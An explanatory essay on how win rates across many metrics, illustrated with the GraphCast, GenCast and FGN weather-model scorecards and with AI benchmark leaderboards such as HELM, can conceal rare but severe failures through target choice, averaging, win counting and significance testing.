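# What win rates across many metrics hide about rare failures

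## What a scorecard win rate is and how it is computed

A scorecard win rate is the percentage of a list of measurements on which a new system does better than an older one. Developers of machine-learning systems use it to sum up a broad comparison in one figure. A well-documented example is GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast the weather from decades of past data. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) reported in *GraphCast* that the model significantly outperformed the most accurate conventional forecasts of the same kind on 90% of 1,380 targets.

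This doesn't mean that GraphCast gave the better forecast nine times out of ten, and the difference matters to anyone who worries about the occasional terrible forecast.

Some terms help to take the claim apart. A *metric* is a rule that turns a system's behaviour on a set of cases into one number, such as mean error or the rate of harmful answers. A *target* is a metric applied to one quantity, task or condition, for example the mean error of temperature forecasts near the ground three days ahead. The *baseline* is the system against which the new one competes, and a *scorecard* is a table showing, target by target, whether the new system did better or worse than the baseline. If the table has *m* targets and the new system has the better score on *W* of them, then

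$$\text{win rate} = \frac{W}{m}$$

For GraphCast *m* is 1,380 and *W* is 1,246, which gives 90.3%.

### Building the GraphCast scorecard

GraphCast covers the globe with a grid of 1,038,240 points, about 28 km apart at the equator, and predicts 227 quantities at each point. Lam and colleagues scored 69 of them. Sixty-five describe the upper air: temperature, humidity, two components of wind, and geopotential (roughly, the height at which the air has a given pressure), each at 13 levels of the atmosphere. The other four are temperature two metres above the ground, two components of wind at ten metres, and air pressure at sea level. Lam and colleagues scored each of the 69 at 20 lead times, every 12 hours from half a day to ten days ahead, which gives 1,380 combinations of quantity and lead time.

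The baseline was HRES, the high-resolution forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by solving the equations of atmospheric physics on a supercomputer. Like GraphCast, HRES gives a single prediction rather than a range of possible ones.

Each cell of the table compares two error figures, one per system, and each figure condenses a year of forecasts. The metric was root mean square error (RMSE). For each forecast from 2018, two a day, the researchers took the gap between the predicted and the actual value at every grid point, squared it, averaged the squares over the globe and took the square root. Then they averaged these roots over the year:

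$$\text{RMSE} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} a_i\,(\hat{x}_{i,d}-x_{i,d})^2}$$

Here *D* is the number of forecasts (729 or 730), *G* the number of grid points, *aᵢ* the relative area around point *i*, *x̂* the forecast and *x* the actual value. Because no network of instruments covers the whole globe, forecasters take the actual value from an *analysis*, a reconstruction of the atmosphere that blends observations with a short forecast. Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against the reconstruction it was trained on, and HRES against ECMWF's starting states, because HRES would otherwise have shown an error at hour zero.

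The formula takes the square root before averaging over the year, whereas the usual practice in many other fields is to take it last. Geer (2015), in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, explains that a separate score for each forecast provides a sample for a significance test, and that pooling all the squares would let the large errors of winter dominate. Taking the root first also gives bad days a little less weight. In Geer's data, five-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface over the northern hemisphere were off by about 20 metres on good summer days and 65 metres in winter. Averaging those two figures gives 42.5 metres, while averaging their squares and then taking the root gives 48.1 metres.

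GraphCast had the lower error in 90.3% of the cells. Lam and colleagues also tested whether chance could explain the difference in each cell over the year, and GraphCast was significantly better in 89.9%. Its losses were mostly in the stratosphere, so excluding the highest levels raises the percentage.

The margins varied. For the height of the 500 hPa surface, a standard headline measure, GraphCast's error was about 7% to 14% lower than HRES's. For temperature near the ground 12 hours ahead, the two systems had almost equal errors. In the win rate, each cell adds either one or zero to *W*, whatever the margin.

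ECMWF ran GraphCast experimentally alongside other outside models, as its *Farewell to the external AI models* recounts, and stopped when it upgraded its own systems in May 2026. GraphCast is no longer a current model, but claims of the same form are still made.

### GenCast and FGN

GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, produces an *ensemble*: many different forecasts from the same starting point, whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. Its baseline was ENS, ECMWF's own ensemble. A new metric came with the new kind of forecast, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole spread of predictions with what happened:

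$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

*F(z)* is the forecast probability that the value will be *z* or lower, *y* is the value that occurred, and the bracketed term is 1 when *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. When the forecast is a single value, the score equals the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome.

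The preprint *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reported that the GenCast model scored significantly better than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. The *Nature* version, *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), reports 97.2%, which is the figure to cite. The two versions started GenCast's forecasts from the initial weather data in different ways, which may explain the small change.

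The published paper also compares the same two systems by the RMSE of their ensemble means. GenCast was as good as ENS or better on 96% of targets, but significantly better on only 78%. Counting only significant wins lowers the win rate a lot here, though it hardly changed GraphCast's, so readers need to know which count a percentage is based on.

Axios' *New Google AI weather model beats most reliable forecast system* (2024) changed the claim slightly by giving the figure as 97.2% of 1,320 "forecast metrics". The 1,320 were targets, all scored with one metric, CRPS. The article also said that the result included extreme weather, cyclone tracks and wind power. Price and colleagues did report gains on all of these, but in tests separate from the 1,320 targets.

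A year later, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) used GenCast as the baseline for a newer DeepMind model, FGN. On forecasts for 2023, FGN had the better CRPS on 99.9% of targets, with an average improvement of 6.5% and a maximum of 18%. The average improvement is probably more useful to a forecaster than the win rate, since a system could also win 99.9% of targets by a tiny margin.

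The win rates 90.3%, 97.2% and 99.9% don't form a rising series, because each uses a different baseline, and the metric and the list of targets also changed between GraphCast and GenCast.

### Where scorecards come from

Scorecards are older than these models. A forecasting centre constantly revises its system and uses scorecards to help decide whether a new version should replace the one in service. *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the Integrated Forecasting System* (Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues, 2018) describes this process at ECMWF, which releases a new version once or twice a year, after its scientists spend 9 to 12 months merging and testing about 100 separate contributions. Most contributions do little on their own, and Geer notes that many useful ones shift the scores by less than 0.5%. Some do unforeseen harm, through a coding error or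 an interaction with another change, and a table with many cells helps the scientists find where that harm occurs.

These tables can also show how clear each win or loss is. An older ECMWF scorecard compares two versions of the forecasting system over most of 2015. ECMWF divided each difference in score by the width of its confidence interval and used the ratio to assign one of seven grades. A ratio above 3 in the new version's favour counts as highly significant, a ratio of at least 1 as significant, and a ratio of at least 0.5 as better but not significantly so. Three matching grades cover results that favour the old version, and the seventh means no real difference. The scorecard ECMWF published for its 2026 upgrade covers ten regions and five kinds of score, and clicking any cell opens a graph of the differences behind it.

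The number of good cells does not settle the decision either. Buizza and colleagues call it a judgement, in which greater physical realism or a useful new product can also count in favour of a new version. They accept that some scores will get worse, since development would stagnate if every score had to improve. They also say that the average scores do not measure the effect on extremes such as tropical cyclones, which ECMWF examines separately.

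ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that scorecards for the 2026 upgrade of the AIFS, ECMWF's own AI forecasting system, showed reduced skill in some areas, most strongly in the Arctic. It justifies the upgrade on the grounds that it adds new variables and improves physical consistency. An expert with the whole scorecard can make this kind of trade-off openly, but someone who has only the win rate can't see it.

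### The case for counting wins

Counting wins still makes sense because the errors in a weather scorecard are in kelvins, metres per second, pascals and grams of water per kilogram of air, which can't be added together. A count uses only the direction of each difference, so changing the unit of any row doesn't change the win rate.

Counting wins also avoids the need to choose weights. To combine all the scores into one index, someone has to decide how much a degree of temperature is worth against a metre per second of wind, and forecasters have been wary of this. COSMO's *NWP Met Test suite* (2016), a presentation from another forecasting consortium, praises scorecards for fitting a lot of information into a compact form, and mentions a unified score only as a possible addition. At ECMWF, Buizza and colleagues decided against a weighted index for the time being, because it can skew priorities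 and hide the complexity of a change. A win rate only partly solves the first problem. Nobody chooses the weights, but every target counts equally, and 65 of every 69 GraphCast targets are in the upper air rather than near the surface, where people live. A win rate can hide complexity too, because it is also a single number.

A win rate is also less sensitive to outliers than the obvious alternative, the average percentage change in error. Suppose a new system cuts the error by 5% on 99 targets, but on one target, where the baseline's error was close to zero, its error is ten times as large. The error on that target rises by 900%, so the average over all 100 targets is about 4% worse, even though the win rate is 99%. The win rate is clearly the better summary if the outlier is just an artefact of dividing by a tiny number, but a real and dangerous defect should affect the summary, as it does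 with the average.

A system that does better on more than a thousand targets, across all heights and lead times, has very likely improved in some general way, whereas a developer can easily find one metric that favors their system. A high win rate is therefore evidence that a model will give forecasters better predictions on an ordinary day.

### Targets are not cases

Some public chatbot leaderboards use a different kind of win rate. A person reads two systems' answers to the same prompt and votes for the better one, and a system's win rate is the share of votes it wins. Each vote concerns a single case, so one disastrous answer loses the system one vote. In a scorecard, the individual cases are averaged before wins are counted.

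The two figures can differ widely. A new weather model might give the better forecast on 55 days out of 100 and the worse one on the other 45, always by the same margin. Its average error is lower, so it wins the target. If this holds for every target, its scorecard win rate is 100%, even though it gives the better forecast for each target on only 55% of days.

### Rare failures, severity and exposure

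A *rare failure* is a bad outcome that occurs in a small share of cases, whatever its severity. Meteorologists call such failures in forecasting "busts". Geer found that forecast errors have a fat tail, meaning that very large errors occur more often than they would under a bell curve.

*Severity* is how much harm a failure does when it occurs, which is not the same as the size of the error. Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019, was that year's costliest tropical cyclone, causing more than $17 billion in damage. Yet GenCast's error in locating it, measured in kilometres, ranked at the 55th percentile among the year's cyclones, according to Price and colleagues.

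*Exposure* is how often people use a system, how much access it has, and how little supervision it gets. If a system fails badly in one case in 10,000, an office that uses it ten times a day will go almost three years, on average, before the first failure, while a service with a million uses a day will have about 100 failures a day. Access and supervision are harder to measure, but they matter as much. An AI assistant that drafts a command for an engineer to check can do less damage than one that runs the same command itself.

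Expected harm is roughly the failure rate times the average severity times the number of uses. A win rate contains none of these factors. The number of uses isn't part of the evaluation, and the failure rate and severity can affect the win rate only through the metric, if at all.

### Where the information goes

Anyone who produces a figure like 90.3% takes four steps, and information about rare failures can drop out at each of them.

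1. Choosing the targets. Lam and colleagues left out 158 of the 227 quantities that GraphCast predicts. Rain and snow were among them, because the reference data for precipitation have known biases. A failure on a quantity outside the list cannot affect the win rate.
2. Averaging the cases. A single error figure in the GraphCast scorecard condenses about 758 million squared errors, from 730 forecasts at more than a million points. The same figure could come from a year of middling forecasts or from a very good year with a few dreadful days.
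3. Counting wins. The size of each difference disappears, and only its direction remains.
4. Testing significance. The test concerns the average difference between the two systems, so a significant win is compatible with worse results in the worst cases.

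## How the choice of targets and rivals changes the result

A win rate is the share of targets on which a model beats its rival, so choosing different targets or a different rival can raise or lower it without any change in the model's forecasts. The GraphCast paper contains enough detail to see how large these effects are.

### The levels in the GraphCast scorecard

Lam and colleagues report GraphCast's share of significant wins on three sets of targets. The share is 89.9% on the full list, 96.9% on the 1,280 targets that remain without the 50 hPa level, which lies about 20 km up in the stratosphere, and 99.7% on the 1,180 that remain without the 100 hPa level as well. These percentages imply that GraphCast had at most one significant win among the 100 targets at 50 hPa and about 64 among the 100 at 100 hPa.

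One likely reason is that Lam and colleagues weighted the training errors at each level by its air pressure, as a stand-in for air density, so the levels from 50 hPa upwards carried only 0.66% of the total weight. They suspect this played some role, but they call the weakness "poorly understood" and add that the stratosphere may be more predictable in one system's reference data than in the other's.

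A forecaster who only cares about weather near the ground can reasonably ignore the 50 hPa level. But 99.7% would have been a misleading headline figure, because any system's win rate rises if you leave out the levels where it does worst. Lam and colleagues used the full list for their headline figure and reported the exclusions as extra information, which seems the right choice.

The full list was already a selection that left out 158 quantities. One is precipitation, 37 are vertical wind speeds, and the other 120 are the remaining upper-air variables at the 24 levels that the scorecard skips. Lam and colleagues took their 13 levels from WeatherBench, a public benchmark for weather models, and their variables from ECMWF's own scorecard. Other people had drawn up both lists, which is a good defence against the charge of cherry-picking.

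But it doesn't make the list neutral. GraphCast also predicts eight levels above 50 hPa, where the training weights are even smaller. The paper doesn't show how it compares with HRES there, because Lam and colleagues evaluated HRES at only 13 levels. Including those eight levels would add 800 targets, and if GraphCast lost them all, its win rate would fall from 90% to 57%. Adding the 15 skipped levels between 125 and 975 hPa instead would add 1,500 targets, and if GraphCast won them all, its win rate would rise to 95%. Both figures are hypothetical, but either list would have looked reasonable in a paper.

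The case for leaving out precipitation is stronger. Scoring forecasts against biased rainfall data would favor a system that reproduced the bias, and GraphCast was trained on those same data. But leaving precipitation out means that a bad rainfall forecast for a flood-producing storm can't count as a loss.

The choice of start times worked against GraphCast. Its reference data for midnight and noon (UTC) use observations from up to nine hours later, while HRES's starting states use observations from no more than three hours later. Lam and colleagues therefore started GraphCast at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., when both systems had three hours of later observations, even though GraphCast forecasts visibly better from midnight and noon.

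### Blurring both systems

The choice of metric also helped GraphCast. Its training minimised squared error over forecasts of up to three days, and squared error rewards hedging. Suppose a 20 m/s gale is equally likely to strike either of two neighbouring places, while the other stays calm. A forecast that picks one place has no error if it is right. If it is wrong, it is off by 20 m/s in both places, for a total squared error of 800, so its average is 400. A forecast of 10 m/s in both places never predicts a gale, but its total squared error is always 200.

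GraphCast's forecasts become blurrier at longer lead times. HRES's physical equations don't blur its forecasts, so Lam and colleagues tested whether GraphCast would keep its lead if HRES's forecasts were blurred too. Using data from 2017, they fitted smoothing filters for both systems, choosing the amount of smoothing that gave the lowest error for each variable, level and lead time. They then compared the smoothed forecasts for 2018, and GraphCast was better on 88.0% of the 1,380 targets, compared with 90.3% without smoothing. Both figures count all wins, whether or not they were statistically significant.

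This is a fair test, and the result suggests that blurring explains few of GraphCast's wins, though it explains more of their margins. Lam and colleagues note that the smoothing rarely changed which system was ahead but generally narrowed the gap. Their filters smooth the whole globe in the same way, so they work less well for quantities such as temperature near the ground, where coasts and mountains create sharp but predictable detail. A more flexible filter might have helped HRES more.

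### Duplicated targets

The GraphCast paper also reports a win rate against Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model from Huawei. GraphCast beat it on 99.2% of 252 targets. These targets followed a list published by Pangu-Weather's developers and included none above the 500 hPa level, so they left out the region where GraphCast is weak. Lam and colleagues also dropped one of the two components of wind at ten metres, saying that the two are highly correlated. The main scorecard counts both components, near the ground and at all 13 levels.

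Near-duplicates like these can change a win rate a lot. Suppose a new system wins six targets and loses four, for a win rate of 60%. If the evaluation counts each of the six won targets at five lead times and each lost target only once, the new system wins 30 of 34, or 88%. The extra targets add almost no information, because a system that is ahead at day five is usually still ahead at day five and a half.

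Listing all ten targets at five lead times would have left the win rate at 60%, so the distortion comes from repeating some targets more than others. GraphCast's scorecard covers lead times evenly but not heights, with 13 rows for temperature in the upper air and one for temperature near the ground.

One remedy is to give near-duplicates less weight. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, do this for benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models. They use a language model to measure the distance *d* between the descriptions of any two benchmarks, and give benchmark *i* the weight

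$$u_i=\frac{1}{\sum_j k(d_{ij})},\qquad k(d)=e^{-d^2/(2h^2)}$$

The function *k* is 1 for identical descriptions and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and *h* sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. A benchmark with no others similar to it gets a weight of 1. Five copies of the same benchmark each get a weight of one fifth, so together they count once. In the example above, the 30 wins would count as six again, and the win rate would fall back to 60%.

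Lin and Lin tested the idea on 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They first fitted a curve to each benchmark to put easy and hard ones on a single scale of ability. They then listed one benchmark four extra times, ranked the models again and measured how far each had moved, repeating this for eight different benchmarks. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights, 0.63 with weights that discount near-duplicates, and 5.91 with a plain average of standardised scores. Even with the discount, one model moved 44 places.

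Real duplication is usually less blatant. When Lin and Lin added an outside organisation's new measurements of 13 benchmarks already in the collection, those benchmarks' share of the total weight rose from 33.8% to 44.1% under equal weighting. A refined version of the discount kept the rise to about two percentage points.

Pruning the list instead throws away evidence. Lin and Lin's predictions of how models would rank on held-back benchmarks improved when they used the whole collection rather than a curated set of ten. In their stricter comparison, the rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.804 to 0.839. The discount protects a ranking against padding, but there is little evidence that it makes the ranking more accurate, since it made no clear difference to these predictions.

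The discount also risks hiding rare failures. Two safety tests may have almost the same description, yet only one may contain the question that sets off a dangerous answer. The weights would still discount that test as a near duplicate. Lin and Lin acknowledge that they did not verify whether the benchmarks they discount most heavily are redundant.

### Selective reporting

The 5,371 scores fill only 10.3% of the table of models and benchmarks. Lin and Lin could not determine why the rest are missing. Many must be missing for ordinary reasons, because some benchmarks are newer than the models and running every benchmark costs money. But developers choose which scores to publish, and they have an obvious interest in making their models look good.

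Even a little selection can change a win rate. Suppose a new model beats its rival on ten of 20 benchmarks, and its developer publishes the ten wins and only two of the losses. The published win rate is 83%. Every number in the table is correct, but a reader can't work out from it that the win rate across all 20 benchmarks is 50%.

Missing scores can make it counterproductive to reduce the weight of duplicated benchmarks. When Lin and Lin let only a quarter of the models have scores on the copied benchmarks, models moved 0.76 places on average with reduced weights, compared with 0.68 with equal weights. This is because a model that reports only one of five identical benchmarks gets a fifth of the weight intended for the group. When Lin and Lin instead computed the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it reports, the average movement fell to 0.15 places.

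A developer can also select among models instead of benchmarks, by testing many variants and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raised this concern about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. The paper plots each developer's highest score against the number of models that developer has released, and the two tend to rise together. This is weak evidence on its own, since a strong laboratory would probably have both more models and better ones.

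*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the claim that testing before release can add 100 points or more to a score. It objects that the number comes from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect. If ten equally good variants get randomly scattered scores, the best will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points would require a standard deviation of about 65. The effect itself is harder to dispute, because the maximum of several noisy scores is biased upwards whatever the spread.

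### Mean win rate against a pool of models

When there are many models and no obvious baseline, a leaderboard can compare each model with all the others. The usual measure is the mean win rate: the share of rivals that a model beats on a benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. With *m* benchmarks and *p* models,

$$\text{mean win rate of } i=\frac{1}{m(p-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb{1}[\,i \text{ beats } j \text{ on benchmark } k\,]$$

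The best-known use of this measure is in HELM, a framework for testing language models from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* describes a system that covers efficiency, bias and toxicity as well as accuracy. These have different units, so counting wins is attractive for the same reasons as in weather forecasting.

A model's mean win rate depends on which other models it is compared with. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three benchmarks. With only these two models, A's mean win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. Now suppose models C and D are added, and the order from best to worst is A, B, C, D on the first two benchmarks and B, C, D, A on the third. A's mean win rate is still 0.67, but B's rises to 0.78, which puts B ahead of A even though A still beats B on two of the three benchmarks.

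| Model | Rivals beaten on benchmark 1 | On benchmark 2 | On benchmark 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/9 = 0.11 |

B is now ahead of A, although neither model has changed and A still beats B on two benchmarks out of three. The added models help B because they rank below B but above A on the third benchmark.

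The mean win rate measures a failure by how many rivals do better, regardless of how badly the model behaves. A drops because it comes last on the third benchmark. If C and D had been even worse there, A would have had a mean win rate of 0.89 and kept its lead with exactly the same behaviour. Perhaps A deserves to drop if that benchmark measures dangerous behaviour, but the size of the drop doesn't reflect how dangerous the behaviour is. The choice of rivals can also favour a developer who releases a model in several sizes, because the smaller versions add weaker rivals that the largest will mostly beat.

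### Arrow's theorem and the instability of rankings

A mean win rate puts models in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method from the 18th century in which a candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Here the benchmarks are the voters. Voting theory therefore applies, including its most famous negative result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate it for leaderboards. With at least three models and three benchmarks, no method of turning the separate rankings into one overall ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

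- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every benchmark puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- No single benchmark decides the overall ranking regardless of the others.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the benchmarks order X and Y, and other models make no difference.

The mean win rate violates the last condition, as the example with C and D shows.

Zhang and Hardt then measured this effect on 11 real leaderboards that use mean win rates, including three from HELM. For each, they took the top 20% of models and searched for the group of weaker models whose addition would change the order most. On more than half of the leaderboards, some top model moved by at least half the length of the ranking. This search finds something close to the worst case, so ordinary additions should change the order less.

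Zhang and Hardt also found that leaderboards tend to be less stable when their benchmarks rank the models more differently. The correlation was 0.61 or 0.50, depending on how they measured the disturbance. On seven leaderboards that use average scores, they simulated replacing some of the correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on a benchmark without changing their order. The overall rankings still changed, and they changed more where the benchmarks' rankings differed more.

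This is a problem for anyone who wants a leaderboard to expose unusual failures. A benchmark that detects a failure the others miss has to rank the models differently, so including it tends to make the overall ranking less stable, whereas repeating a single benchmark many times would make the ranking as stable as possible.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Beyond Arrow*, because Arrow's theorem requires a method that works for every possible combination of rankings, and real metrics don't produce every combination. For example, models can sometimes be arranged along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance from it in either direction. With an odd number of such metrics, a majority vote between each pair of models gives a consistent ranking, and adding another model that fits the pattern can't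 reverse the order of two existing ones.

Without such a pattern, majority votes can produce cycles. Gordienko and colleagues found an example in HELM's results for a formal logic exam, using accuracy, speed and output length as metrics. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of them, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects they examined. They also confirmed the problem with mean win rates, finding that adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

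Across many small groups of these models, majority votes among three metrics gave a consistent ranking every time when all three measured accuracy, and 81% of the time when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. The reply therefore works best where the metrics nearly agree, which is also where a leaderboard is least informative about unusual failures. When no consistent ranking exists, Gordienko and colleagues recommend publishing a shortlist and the comparisons that conflict.

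Circles can also mislead a developer who compares each new version only with the previous one. Suppose each upgrade improves nine of ten targets by one point and worsens the other by ten points, with a different target worsening each time. Each new version has a win rate of 90% against the previous one. After nine upgrades, nine of the ten targets are two points worse than at the start, so the latest version has a win rate of 10% against the original.

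At least one newer HELM leaderboard, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), ranks models by average score. Its best open-weights model has a mean score of 0.786. That score doesn't change when other models are added, but it still depends on which benchmarks the average includes.

### Failures that have no target

All these methods rearrange measured wins and losses, so none of them can reveal a failure that nobody made a target.

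GraphCast has a small defect of this kind. Its forecasts contain spurious patterns with a wavelength of about 100 km, which seem to grow with lead time. Lam and colleagues found them by breaking the forecasts down by wavelength, and attribute them to how the model converts data between its internal mesh and the map grid. Such short wavelengths make up very little of the signal, so the defect hardly affects the RMSE, and the scorecard has no row for it.

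Comparisons can leave out cases in the same way. When Lam and colleagues compared forecasts of the paths of tropical cyclones, they used only storms that both systems had detected, because a storm that a system misses has no predicted path to measure. A system could therefore improve its average by missing difficult storms, but they checked that the two systems detected cyclones at similar rates, which largely addresses this problem.

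Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Who Defines "Best"?* that chatbot leaderboards reflect what benchmark designers consider important, rather than the goals of the people choosing a model. Designers also tend to test for the failures they already know about. The variables in GraphCast's scorecard came from one that ECMWF uses to compare versions of a physics-based system. Such a system doesn't blur its forecasts to reduce its error, so ECMWF had little reason to include a target for sharpness. GraphCast does blur its forecasts, and this could only improve its scores on the targets it inherited.

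## How averaging cases and counting wins outweigh rare, severe failures

Even when a failure does fall on one of the targets, it can leave the win rate untouched. Suppose an evaluator tests two systems on the same 1,000 cases. The baseline has an error of 1.0 on 999 of them and an error of 10 on the last one. The new system has an error of 0.9 on the 999 and 60 on the last one. Their mean errors are

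$$\frac{999\times 1.0+10}{1000}=1.009\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{999\times 0.9+60}{1000}=0.959$$

so the new system wins the target while doing six times worse on the rare case. It would keep winning until its error on that case reached about 110.

### Averaging within a target

The limit of 110 comes from adding up the small gains. An improvement of 0.1 on 999 cases is worth 99.9 in total, so the error on the remaining case can grow by that much before the mean gets worse. More generally, if the bad cases make up a share *p* of the total and the new system improves every other case by *g*, it still wins the target as long as

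$$\text{extra error on each bad case}<\frac{g\,(1-p)}{p}$$

The right-hand side grows as *p* shrinks, so a rarer failure can be more severe without making the system miss the target. If the bad case occurred once in 10,000 cases instead of once in 1,000, the new system could have an error of about 1,010 on it and still win.

This isn't always a mistake. If harm is proportional to error, the new system does less harm in total, and anyone who bears the consequences of all 1,000 cases should prefer it. The mean is misleading when harm grows faster than error, which is common. Sixty wind forecasts that are each off by 1 m/s harm nobody, but a single forecast that is off by 60 m/s could leave a town unprepared for a hurricane.

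Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight. In the example, the new system then loses, with a mean squared error of 4.41 against the baseline's 1.10, and it would lose with any error above about 17 on the rare case. The GraphCast scorecard squares errors only within each forecast, so it gives extra weight to a region with large errors but not to a day with large errors. If the 1,000 cases were daily forecasts and the errors were their RMSEs, the new system would win.

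A global average can hide a large error in a small region. Suppose a wind forecast is off by 2 m/s everywhere except in a storm covering 100 grid points, an area about the size of Scotland, where it is off by 30 m/s. Because the map has more than a million points, the storm raises that day's RMSE by only about 1%. If the forecast's error were 2% smaller everywhere else, it would beat a rival that was off by 2 m/s everywhere, including in the storm.

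Yes-or-no metrics lose information about severity before any averaging starts. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an AI agent's average success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from deleting files, since each counts as one failed task.

### Counting across targets

A second loss of information follows when the evaluator counts wins. Suppose a new system reduces the error by 1% on 95 targets and increases it by 40% on the other five. Its win rate is 95%, but the average change in error is

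$$\frac{95\times(-1\%)+5\times 40\%}{100}=+1.05\%$$

so on average it is slightly worse than the baseline. The two summaries would agree only if the five losses were smaller than 19% each.

A significance test on the wins doesn't solve this problem. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, describes the two tests that researchers can most easily apply to such a list. The simpler one is the *sign test*. If two systems were equally good, each would win about half of the *N* targets, as if a coin toss decided each one. For large *N*, the new system is significantly better at the usual 5% level if its wins number at least

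$$\frac{N}{2}+1.96\,\frac{\sqrt N}{2}$$

With 100 targets, that means 60 wins, so 95 is far more than enough. The result would be the same if the error on the five lost targets had risen by 4,000%.

The *signed-rank test*, which the statistician Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945, does use some information about size. The evaluator ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring whether they are wins or losses, and then adds up the ranks of the wins and those of the losses separately. If the smaller sum, *T*, is far below what chance would produce, the difference is significant. For large *N* the evaluator computes

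$$z=\frac{T-\tfrac14 N(N+1)}{\sqrt{\tfrac1{24}N(N+1)(2N+1)}}$$

and any value below −1.96 is significant.

In the example, the 95 wins are all the same size, so each gets the average rank of 48, while the five losses have an average rank of 98. A loss 40 times as large as a win therefore counts only about twice as much. The rank sums are 4,560 for the wins and 490 for the losses, which gives *z* = −7.0, so the new system is overwhelmingly better by this test too.

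Demšar's worked example shows how little one severe failure matters to either test. He compared two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 data sets. He measured *AUC* (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The version with a tuned setting was better on ten data sets, worse on two and equal on two. The rank sums were 93 and 12, and with 14 data sets the difference is significant if the smaller sum is 21 or less. The difference was also significant by the sign test, but only barely.

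On the breast cancer data set, one of the two where the tuned version lost, the AUC fell from 0.599 to 0.591. If it had fallen to 0.299, far worse than guessing, the tuned version's average AUC would have been lower than the original's. But the number of wins would have been the same, and the smaller rank sum would have risen only from 12 to 19, so the tuned version would still have been significantly better on both tests.

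Demšar considers this resistance to outliers an advantage. He objects to averages because a total failure on one data set can outweigh fair results on most others, and he thinks researchers generally want a classifier that works well on as many problems as possible. That preference is reasonable for someone choosing a general-purpose learning method, who can try another one when it fails, but it's poorly suited to judging a system whose failures hurt people before anyone notices them.

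### Being right often and losing anyway

Gamblers and traders know the difference between how often they are right and how much they lose when they are wrong. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but holds positions that make money only if it falls. The prediction and the positions are consistent if the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1% and a 10% chance of falling by 20%, because a rise is then the more likely outcome, but betting on it loses 1.1% on average.

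Taleb contrasts two ways of keeping score over *n* forecasts:

$$\text{tally}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb 1[\text{forecast }t\text{ is right}],\qquad \text{payoff}=\sum_{t=1}^{n} g(x_t)$$

Here *g(x)* is the gain or loss from outcome *x*. A win rate is the same kind of tally, but it counts targets instead of forecasts.

A tally of wins also looks more trustworthy than it is. Taleb notes that, for independent forecasts, the win rate approaches a bell curve with standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where *p* is the chance of being right and *n* is the number of forecasts, no matter how extreme the losses are. An average payoff dominated by rare, huge losses needs a much larger sample to stabilize. The win rate can therefore be very stable because it leaves out the size of the losses, which is hard to measure.

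Counting failures has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an evaluator counts every loss above a threshold *K* as exactly *K*. If losses follow a bell curve and one in 100 exceeds the threshold, the true total of those large losses is only about 14% higher than the estimate. But many losses have a fat tail, in which the chance of exceeding *K* falls only as a power, $K^{-\alpha}$. The true total is then $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times the estimate. If 20% of people own 80% of the land, for example, *α* is about 1.16, and the estimate is too low by a factor of seven.

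Taleb's argument is weaker for metrics with a floor and a ceiling. An AUC can't fall below zero, so a single bad target can lower an average only so much, although the real-world harm behind that score has no such limit. His examples also have the advantage that all gains and losses are in money.

### Can losses on different targets be compared?

When results have no common unit like money, a defender of win rates can reply that the sizes of the differences mean nothing. Demšar makes this point about averages, quoting an earlier author's doubt that error rates in different domains are comparable. If they aren't, "1.05% worse on average" might be as arbitrary as a win rate.

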